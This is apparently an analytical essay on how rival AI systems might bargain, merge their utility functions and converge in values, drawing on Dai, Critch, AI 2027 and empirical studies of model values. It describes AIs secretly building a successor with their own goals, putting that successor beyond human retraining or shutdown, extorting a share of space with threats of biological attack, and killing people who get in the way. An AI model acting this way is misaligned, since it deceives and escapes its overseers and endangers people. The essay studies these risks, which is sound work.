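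If the northern system judges repair plans by reliability, the better it gets at judging, the more consistently it will reject plans that sacrifice reliability for lower prices. That makes things worse for people who would prefer the lower prices. Six of the tasks set by Maryanskyy and colleagues were about ethics and policy, including how to allocate donated organs. Judges with different priorities could pick different winners on these tasks without getting any facts wrong.

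The northern system could also copy the coastal forecasting method and use it for its own ends, without keeping the system that developed it. That would be harder if the method and the rival system's aim were hard to separate within one neural network. Keeping the whole network running would then preserve the rival's aim for a while, but the rival might later become strong enough to challenge the northern system.

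The winner would have reason to listen to its rival about prices in one case, where it ultimately wants what the region's residents want but is unsure how much they would pay to avoid a blackout. The coastal system's lower figure could then be useful evidence. But in that case the two systems share a final aim and disagree about a fact, namely what the residents want. A system whose final aim differs can't count on being useful to the winner, so it would have to secure a place for that aim while it still has enough power to bargain.

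## If two systems merge, what survives of the weaker one's values?

A system that loses a contest has reason to copy the winner's methods but not its values. If it protects its final goal, as Bostrom expects, it will give up part of that goal only in exchange for something.

A merger lets the weaker system accept partial success instead of risking complete failure, because the successor gives some weight to each system's aims.

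Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, set out an early version of the idea by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a company don't act in its owners' interests. Dai argued that AIs could avoid those too, by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. (A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much a system wants it.) If this is right, Dai added, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into one.

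People now call such deals value handshakes. LessWrong's page on *values handshakes* quotes an example by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI from Earth wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one from the Andromeda galaxy wants thumbtacks. Either could lose a war completely, and even the winner might end up too weak to resist a third party. According to *What is a "value handshake"?*, AIs with incompatible aims might divide the universe by military strength, while AIs with compatible aims might merge. The weaker side can fare very differently under these two deals.

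### What the weights buy

Let *U*₁ and *U*₂ be the two systems' utility functions, and let *w* be the first system's weight, between 0 and 1. The successor maximises

*U* = *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂.

Suppose the coastal system, which would win a fight with probability 0.7, merges with the northern system at *w* = 0.7. The successor has to divide the battery between the two aims, and *x* is the share it uses for the coastal one.

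If each system values every unit of the battery equally, the successor maximises 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*), which equals 0.3 + 0.4*x*. This is largest when *x* = 1, so the coastal aim gets the whole battery and the northern system gets nothing despite its 30% weight. The northern system could have expected 0.2 of the battery from a fight, so it would refuse this merger.

If both systems have logarithmic utility, each doubling of a system's share is worth the same to it, so the first few units matter most. The successor then maximises 0.7 ln *x* + 0.3 ln(1 − *x*), where *x* is the stronger system's share. The maximum is where 0.7/*x* = 0.3/(1 − *x*), or *x* = 0.7, so the battery divides 70 to 30. Square-root utility, where extra units lose value more slowly, gives about 84 to 16. The weaker system's share therefore depends on how quickly extra units lose value to each side, as well as on the weights.

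When every unit is worth the same, no choice of weights will reliably produce a 70–30 split. The coastal aim gets the whole battery if its weight, *w*, is above 0.5 and none of it if *w* is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every division of the battery scores the same, so the successor could choose any of them. The systems could instead write the split into a contract that binds the successor. They could also hold a lottery that gives the coastal aim all the weight with probability 0.7, but the successor would then keep only one of the two aims.

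The weaker system can do better in decisions that don't involve dividing a single resource, and most decisions don't. Suppose the coastal system values avoiding a blackout at $5 million and the northern system at $50 million. If both measure utility in dollars, the successor values it at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = $18.5 million. When there is a 2% chance of a blackout, the successor will pay up to $370,000 for enough reserve to prevent it, while the coastal system alone would have paid at most $100,000. The northern system contributes $15 million of the $18.5 million despite its lower weight, because it values avoiding a blackout ten times as much.

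A weighted sum of two systems' utilities needs a common unit. Doubling every number in one system's utility function doesn't change how that system acts alone, but it doubles the system's influence on the sum. A weight of 0.3 therefore means little until the parties agree on how to compare their scales, and each would gain by exaggerating how much it cares.

### Betting on who predicts better

Two systems that merge may also disagree about what will happen. Dai proposed averaging their beliefs as well as their utility functions. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that a successor with fixed weights can then miss a deal both parties would prefer.

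In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot and a 10% chance of looking green, while Bob thinks the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second arrangement, but a robot with fixed weights would never follow it, because the colour doesn't change how much either of them wants cake.

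Critch studied policies that are Pareto optimal, which means that no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. Such a policy has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each party's weight by the probability which that party gave to whatever the machine goes on to observe. If the parties gave it probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first party's new weight is

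*wp*₁ / (*wp*₁ + (1 − *w*)*p*₂).

Suppose the parties start with equal weights of 0.5, and one gave a probability of 0.8 to what happened while the other gave it 0.4. Multiplying each party's weight by its probability gives 0.4 and 0.2, and dividing these by their sum, 0.6, gives new weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, uses the same calculation, but here it revises how much each party's aims count.

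Both parties accept this because each trusts its own forecasts and so expects its own weight to increase. The agreement therefore tests which party predicts better, and the test continues after the merger.

The test can shift weight to the weaker system if its forecasts are better. Suppose the coastal system starts with 70% of the weight and the northern system with 30%. Before each of two storms, the coastal system puts the chance of a line failure at 0.4, while the northern system puts it at 0.8. If a line fails in the first storm, the coastal system's weight falls to 54% and the northern system's rises to 46%. If a line fails in the second storm too, the northern system leads by 63% to 37%.

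It can also leave the worse predictor with almost no influence. Suppose the two systems start with equal weights, and for each of 20 storms the northern system gives an 80% chance that a line will fail while the coastal system gives 40%. A line fails in 16 of the storms. Each failure doubles the northern system's weight relative to the coastal system's (0.8/0.4), and each storm without a failure divides it by three (0.6/0.2). The final ratio is 2¹⁶/3⁴, or about 809 to 1. With logarithmic utility, the coastal aim would get about 0.1% of any resource the successor still had to divide. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, it would get nothing. A party that gave zero probability to something that then happened would lose all its weight permanently.

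The storms are evidence about power lines, not about whether reliability matters more than low prices. Yet the successor ends up caring almost entirely about reliability. Critch suggests that a person whose outlook changed this way might feel they had discovered the answer to a moral question. An observer of the merged system could make the same mistake, even though a test of methods had changed the system's values without giving any reason to think the new ones better.

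How much this matters depends on how long the disagreement lasts. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If their beliefs are the same, the weights never change, and a fixed weighted sum, which the economist John Harsanyi had already recommended, is enough. Capable systems that pooled their evidence might agree on most forecasts. Critch also suggests that a party could give up some of its weight in return for information. The northern system could then trade its storm data for more influence before the merger instead of gaining it afterwards.

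The bets may also be worth less than they seem. Alice and Bob together expect 54, but the robot's policy can deliver only 30, since one of them will get no cake. Cutting the cake in half would have delivered 40.

### The negotiated successor in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about superhuman AI, describes how such a deal might come about. In both of its endings, an American and a Chinese AI jointly design a successor called Consensus-1.

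In the "race" ending, neither AI has the goals its developers intended. The two AIs publicly propose a successor that will want both America and China to flourish, but secretly build one that inherits the goals of both AIs. This is a merger in the formula's sense, although the story doesn't specify the weights.

The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* is closer to a contract. The American AI, Safer-4, serves the people who control it, while the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, mainly wants computing power and interesting research problems. Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The merged system, Consensus-1, has the overriding purpose of enforcing this treaty. A fixed split makes sense because both sides seem to want as many of those resources as they can get. If each side valued every extra unit as much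 as the last, maximizing a weighted sum of their values could leave DeepCent-2 with nothing.

The story shows how forecasters think a merger could work, but it is weak evidence that one would happen. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario written with help from the same team, also ends with a Consensus-1. Its author first tried an ending without one, and then an ending in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author couldn't tell whether the resemblance to *AI 2027* reflected reality or only a lack of imagination.

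### Checking the successor

Dai thought that merging would be easier to verify than trading. Parties that merge can check the new AI while they build it, whereas a trading partner has to establish what code an existing rival is really running, which is hard for the reasons described earlier. But merging parties also have to check that each side hands over everything it has.

In *AI 2027*, the two sides do this by replacing their hardware in stages, at the same pace, with chips that can run only Consensus-1. If one side broke the deal 30% of the way through, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already enforced the treaty, as well as all of its rival's. Either side could hide a datacentre, but Consensus-1 would search for it with most of that side's own machines. Cheating is least risky at the beginning, so they can replace the most important chips first.

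The weaker system may find it harder to check the successor's goals. If the coastal system were much better at designing AI, it could build in a flaw that the northern system couldn't find. World leaders are in this position in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*. They approve Consensus-1 without understanding it, and it eventually betrays many of them. Even the AIs that designed it are not entirely sure they gave it the goals they agreed on.

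A merger could solve the commitment problem that arises when power is about to shift. Under a treaty, a partner that grows stronger may break the agreement, but a successor has good reason to protect the agreed goals if it actually has them.

Some minds may be unable to merge but able to rewrite themselves. Dai suggested that a group of them could all adopt the same combined utility function and have a trusted third party check that each had done so. This process might stop with two groups left, since nobody would remain to act as the third party.

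### Paying for threats

If the weights reflect what each side could get by fighting, a system can gain influence by becoming more destructive. Suppose the northern system installs software that would triple the coastal system's losses in a fight, from 0.1 of the battery to 0.3, without improving its own chance of winning. The minimum share the coastal system would accept then falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the northern system could demand up to 0.6 instead of 0.4. Both sides therefore have a reason to prepare threats before they negotiate, even though the threats produce nothing.

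*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes an extreme case in which two AIs that don't share human goals, Agent-4 and Deep-2, put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They threaten to try anyway, using conventional and biological weapons, unless an American AI called Elara-3 agrees to share the universe. Elara-3 agrees and keeps Earth but only 25% of space, while Deep-2 gets 50% and Agent-4 gets 25%.

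If Elara-3 had a 90% chance of winning and was indifferent to risk, accepting a 25% share would make sense only if it thought a war would do damage worth at least 65% of everything at stake. In the story, it accepts because it cares about the people who would die and won't risk losing everything. The other two AIs have neither concern, so the terms favour them even though they are weaker.

A system could try to remove this incentive by committing in advance to ignore any threat that a rival created only to improve its bargaining position. It would then need to tell such threats apart from ordinary defences, and it might have to fight a rival that didn't believe the commitment. Critch leaves related problems open, including how to stop parties from exaggerating how well they would do without a deal and how to protect the successor from some kinds of extortion.

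### Values that can't be averaged

The formula needs a utility function for each system, but a real system may not have one. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has a jumble of conflicting drives and can't easily tell which are its real goals. It avoids the question by designing its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4, and leaves the details for later. Agent-5 therefore brings a largely unspecified aim to the merger.

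If two neural networks each had a separate part that ranked outcomes, a successor could average the two rankings, once the parties had agreed on a common scale. This wouldn't work for a network whose aims couldn't be separated from the rest of what it does. Systems with separable aims would be easier to merge and might outcompete the others for that reason, whether or not their aims were better.

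Some values are rules rather than quantities. Suppose the inland system refuses to lie to residents, and it joins a merger in which honesty gets 30% of the weight. The successor will lie whenever the benefit to its other aims is large enough, so no part of the rule survives. The inland system could insist on honesty as a fixed constraint, but the others would want something in return.

Human control also makes a merger harder, because if a system lets its operators retrain it or switch it off, they could later undo the deal. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the treaty takes precedence over any future orders or attempts to retrain Consensus-1. AIs that wanted to merge would have a reason to put their successor beyond human correction, even if one of them had previously accepted such correction.

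### Parties with nothing to bargain with

Critch points out that maximising one party's utility and ignoring the other's is also Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't guarantee the weaker party anything, and that party's share depends on what it could get without a deal. If the inland system were so weak that it would rather surrender everything than fight, the other two could leave it out of the merger, giving its utility a weight of zero. Better forecasts wouldn't help it later, because zero times any probability is still zero.

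People could be in the same position. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs negotiate only for themselves, and Consensus-1 kills almost everyone once people get in its way. In the slowdown ending, Americans do well because Safer-4 bargains for them. Nobody bargains for the Chinese government, and DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow it in return for a few percent more of the resources in space.

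A small weight could still be valuable to a party with modest wants. If both sides had logarithmic utility, a 1% weight would secure 1% of the resources, which might be more than enough for people if the resources included other galaxies. But if both sides valued each additional unit as much as the last, a 1% weight would secure nothing without a contract.

Parties that expect to become weak therefore have reason to negotiate early. The *AI 2027* team has since proposed that people do this themselves. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the proposal, in which the United States and China would agree to a verified ban on runaway AI self-improvement, delaying superintelligence until 2040. The two governments would make that deal while they still controlled the machines.

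## How varied would the outcomes be?

A merger combines different values by agreement. Systems that never merge could also end up with the same values, either because competition eliminates rivals with different ones or because capable minds reason their way to one morality. The range of possible futures depends largely on whether either of these happens.

### Would competition favour cooperation?

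Many people fear that competition would leave only systems that care about gaining resources, because pursuing any other aim slows growth. Optimists reply that human values came from fierce competition too. Animals that helped each other often did better than those that didn't, which is probably why people feel affection for friends and anger at cheats. AI systems under similar pressure might develop something like kindness or fairness.

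Cooperation benefits agents when they meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, can communicate, and have roughly equal power. A system stronger than all its rivals combined would have little need for partners. Cooperation among AI systems also might not extend to people who have nothing to offer them.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when some of these conditions are missing. They had three models write strategies for three games, with instructions to put either the group or themselves first. Then 512 simulated users played the games in groups of 4 or 64. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. The players were anonymous and couldn't communicate.

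In one game, each player either keeps a point or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all the players. If everyone contributes, each gets two points, and if nobody does, each keeps one. A contributor gets back half of their own point in a group of four (2/4), but only 0.03 of it in a group of 64 (2/64).

| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
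|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the worst possible total score to 100% for the best. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some consist entirely of cooperators, who earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the population is cooperative, the chance that a random group contains only cooperators is 1 in 16 for a group of four and about 1 in 18 quintillion for a group of 64.

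The games had no reputations or communication, so these results don't refute the optimists. But large numbers of AI agents might well interact as strangers, and selection could then favour selfishness.

The starting models may matter too. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection among agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the company behind the model was the best predictor of the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash populations that started with a bias ended up aggressive in up to 77% of runs, while GPT-5.4 Mini populations ended up cooperative in 70% of runs with one prompting style.

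Selection can also remove a trait that nobody is trying to remove. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent earned 100 units per answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors cost nothing, but each token of output cost one unit. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

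Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second. The second market favoured agents for writing less, not for being wrong, but those agents skipped the working they needed to get the answer right. The agents never learned the rules or their own results, so they weren't gaming the market. Accuracy is a skill rather than a value, but a value that made a system slower or more expensive could disappear in the same way.

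The second market also lost most of its variety. In eight of ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single one of the original 20. When the researchers instead replaced two agents at random each round, which gave about the same turnover, descendants of nearly seven of the original agents survived on average. So turnover alone would have caused most of the loss, and selection further reduced the number of surviving lines to about one.

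Even if competition favours cooperation as an approach, it may not favour cooperative values. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out the consequences of every theft. A system that could calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it might cooperate for centuries without caring about its partners, and it would stop cooperating if cheating ever became worthwhile.

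### Can a system keep its values while it competes?

A patient system with almost any values could copy the tactics of a purely competitive one, then later use what it gained for its own aims. If all systems did this, competition would change their approaches but not their values, so the values present at the start could last indefinitely.

A system that expands by building successors has to make sure they share its values. Suppose the northern and coastal grid systems could each grow by 10% a year this way. The northern system checks every successor's values, which slows its growth to 8%. The coastal system doesn't check, and it loses 3% of its resources each year to successors that no longer aim for low prices.

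After 200 years, the coastal system's descendants have about 39 times the resources of the northern system's descendants. But the coastal descendants that still want low prices have grown by only 6.7% a year (1.10 × 0.97), so they have less than a tenth of the northern descendants' resources. The careless system has won the competition, but nearly all the resources now belong to systems with values that neither original system wanted.

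If checks were easy and reliable, this advantage would mostly disappear. AI systems can copy themselves exactly, which helps, but an exact copy is no more capable than the original. The more a new design differs from the old one, the harder it is to verify that its values are the same, so the pressure towards carelessness would probably be strongest when systems are improving quickly.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers a more hopeful form of selection. People who care about the distant future have more reason to save, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. But people can be patient in pursuing almost any goal, including owning more galaxies than a rival. The most important decisions may also be made long before patient people have built up that wealth.

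Continuing competition wouldn't necessarily produce the same values in every possible future. Competitors are a large part of each other's environment, so different starting populations could settle into different stable arrangements. Animals still carry features inherited from ancestors that lived hundreds of millions of years ago, despite constant competition since then.

### Would reflection lead to one morality?

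The philosopher Michael Smith gave a reason to expect agreement even without selection. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019), Smith argued that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, so rational and fully informed people would probably resolve their remaining disagreements. He thought the best explanation for this convergence is that there are moral facts, independent of anyone's opinions, that people can discover. If so, very capable AI systems might discover them too.

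Hassan objects that views can converge for reasons unrelated to good reasoning, so agreement alone isn't evidence that people have found the truth. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. The change began largely as a concession to a stronger party, but it became a sincere belief within a few generations, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

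Forethought doubts that reflection would produce enough agreement. People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. With advanced technology, someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied desires could each pursue their aim directly, and the lives they considered best might have little in common. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two walkers heading in different directions get further apart the longer they walk.

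The argument applies whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, different minds have little reason to reach exactly the same moral views, even if they reason without mistakes. Even two people who want to maximize happiness could disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

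Small chances of disagreement add up. If two minds had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten independent moral questions, they would agree on all ten only about 35% of the time. This matters a great deal if, as Forethought assumes, a future that gets one important question wrong loses most of its possible value. If such a future is instead almost as good as the best one, partial agreement would be enough.

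Better reasoning should still resolve disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, such as one between the grid systems over how much residents would pay to avoid a blackout.

### Are models' values growing alike?

The best-known evidence for convergence is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They estimated a utility function from each model's choices and found that more capable models gave the outcomes more similar scores. They suspect that the main cause is overlapping training data. If so, the models became alike without comparing their values or testing them against each other.

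Part of the trend may come from models choosing more consistently. Suppose two models' underlying preferences have a correlation of 0.8, but random noise makes up half the variation in each model's measured scores. The measured correlation would be only 0.4. If noise fell to 5% of the variation, the measured correlation would rise to 0.76, even though neither model's preferences had changed. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more consistently, so a drop in noise probably explains some of the trend.

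*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models' results on moral dilemmas varied less. This finding is ambiguous in the same way, because the models could be approaching a shared morality or each could only have become more predictable. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealized set of values. But it describes values using only ten dimensions, so two systems could match on all ten and still disagree about a particular decision.

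The models' preferences may also be less orderly than a utility function suggests. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took 100 statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model with coherent preferences should choose a more desirable version over the unrelated statements at least as often as a less desirable one.

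With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 passed this test in 80% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 59%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 74%, so coherence didn't simply increase with size. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so they weren't confused about which versions were better.

The test is strict: one small dip across seven versions counts as a failure, even though the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. It also measures consistency within each model, not agreement between models. But it shows that a model's choices can be largely predictable without fitting a fully consistent ranking. Coherence was lowest on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree strongly and a claim that models share values would matter most.

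Other measurements show lasting differences between companies. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) had 21 models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. Models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. Within most companies, the more capable models were further from the average American, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority. These differences are compatible with some convergence, because models could all move in roughly that direction and still differ from each other.

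Forcing models to choose between two good things may reveal more of these differences. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 such choices and found that different companies' models had systematically different priorities.

The measurements suggest that current models have broadly similar values but rank them differently. These shared values aren't necessarily good. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. Developers can therefore make models' values more alike or more varied, at least for now.

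### One winner or ten survivors?

If strength decides a contest and is unrelated to values, it matters a great deal which system wins. In the thought experiment from *The Polarity Problem* described earlier, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave each new AGI a 10% chance of having good values. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one has good values is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the strongest then eliminates the others, the survivor still has a 10% chance of having good values, however many systems competed.

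The 65% figure can overstate the advantage of having ten survivors. On average, only one of the ten would have good values, so good values would have the same expected share of power as with a single winner. Ten equally powerful survivors would be much safer than one winner if one good system could protect people. But if it took at least five, the chance of success would be under 0.2%, and a single winner would be safer.

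Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a minority of good systems could often be enough to protect people. Those systems could speak up for people, and people could join coalitions, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems to one, but add that long wars between AIs could kill people even if many of the AIs were on humanity's side.

The calculation also assumes that the ten systems' values are independent, but similar training would make them less so. If there were an even chance that a shared training method had made all ten turn out the same way, the chance of at least one good system would fall from 65% to about 38%.

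If a system's values affect its chance of winning, the odds that a single winner is good will change. Suppose that good systems are half as likely to win as others because they spend effort on helping people. With many competitors, the chance of a good winner falls from 10% to about 5%. If their honesty instead attracts allies and makes them twice as likely to win, the chance rises to about 18%. Strong enough selection in either direction would make the possible futures more alike, but it would make them better only if it favored good systems.

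If all capable systems ended up with the same values, it would matter less who built the first one. The values would be very important, because any flaw in them would appear no matter who built it. The builder could still matter if the systems obeyed orders, since identical systems serving different governments could produce very different outcomes.

Whether several systems survive may depend on timing. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first system attacks as soon as it can and the second prepares a defence. The first wins if its attack takes less time to prepare than its lead plus the time the second needs to prepare its defence. With a 30-day lead and a defence that takes ten days, an attack succeeds if it takes less than 40 days to prepare. The model excludes bargaining, so it probably overstates the chance of a single winner, but it suggests that smaller leads and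 faster defences would help several systems survive.

### How much moral variety is best?

More variety isn't always better. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of people to share power over the long-term future is between about 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as randomly chosen people do today. The estimate weighs several benefits against the risk of including someone dangerous.

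One benefit is a better chance of including what Forethought calls a "bodhisattva", someone strongly committed to the right values. If most people care only about nearby galaxies, distant ones would be cheap. Bodhisattvas would buy them, and so would rivals who want them for an incompatible use. The value of the future would be the bodhisattvas' share of what the two groups buy. In Forethought's example, each group makes up 1 in 10,000 people.

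Forethought then adds "destroyers", who would ruin everything if they could. The last column below assumes that 1 in 100,000 people is a destroyer, which is within Forethought's range of guesses.

| People sharing power | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | about 0% |

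Without destroyers, the value levels off at 50% because bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common. If destroyers are included, adding people eventually does more harm than good. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could ever destroy so much, so it gives the last column less weight.

Larger groups can also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on some shared good as much as one cent spent on their own project. Nobody would pay for it alone. But if more than 100 people each agreed to contribute a dollar, each would get more than a dollar's worth of value.

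The third benefit is better reflection, because people who share power can argue as equals, whereas a lone ruler might hear only from flatterers. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from increasing the number of powerful people from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred, though rare moral insights might require a group of about 10,000.

These numbers depend heavily on guesses, and overall, Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher than its models suggest. For example, the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it. They also assume that the people they count differ from each other. A million copies of one AI might add little variety, and a small group that took power together would probably think alike too.

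### Keeping variety, and what it costs

One way to preserve different values is to let the people who hold them trade. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, people with conventional ideas of a good life keep the Milky Way, while a smaller group that wants as much happiness as possible gets the other galaxies. Both get nearly everything they want. Trade, like mergers, works badly when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. It also invites threats, since a group could threaten to create something its neighbours find terrible unless they give it what it wants.

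In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Will MacAskill considers such trade the most likely route to a future close to the best possible. He still puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5% to 10% of the best possible.

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo et al., 2025) proposes managing disagreement instead of trying to end it. It compares society to a quilt of different patches stitched together. Communities would keep their own norms but share ways of learning, adapting and settling disputes. On the grid, the northern district could buy more reserve power than the coastal one, but both would follow an agreed procedure for decisions that affected the line between them.

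Leibo and colleagues deny that this is relativism, because some ways of preventing conflict work better than others and people can study which ones do. The arrangement still has a moral drawback, because each community has to tolerate some practices it considers wrong. It is mainly meant to stop conflicts from escalating, so it does less for people whose own community mistreats them if they are too weak to start a conflict.

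Some supporters of decentralized AI would give each community its own AI system, with limited powers and a duty to help that community's members work together. Larger groups would settle their differences by building on agreements between smaller ones. This would preserve variety within one world, and a mistake in one system wouldn't affect every community.

Critics doubt that systems that look after people could survive competition, because doing so would slow their expansion. Requiring every system to look after some people might not help, because the most competitive systems would do only the minimum needed to pass inspection. Willis and colleagues found a similar decline in large groups of agents, although those agents had no institutions to prevent it.

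A possible compromise is a common authority that prevents a few kinds of disaster and leaves everything else to the communities. In Bostrom's terms, this could be a singleton that contains many different ways of life. The authority would have to be strong enough to stop any system that broke the rules, so if it made a mistake or one group captured it, the damage would be very hard to reverse. Variety would then depend on the values of whoever controlled the authority.

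Supporters of limits on AI point to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It set deadlines before replacements were available at scale, which pushed companies to develop them. Critics answer that giving up those chemicals was cheap, while a company or country that accepted limits on its AI could lose a decisive advantage. A system could also exceed the limits gradually, and hiding this might be much easier than detecting it.
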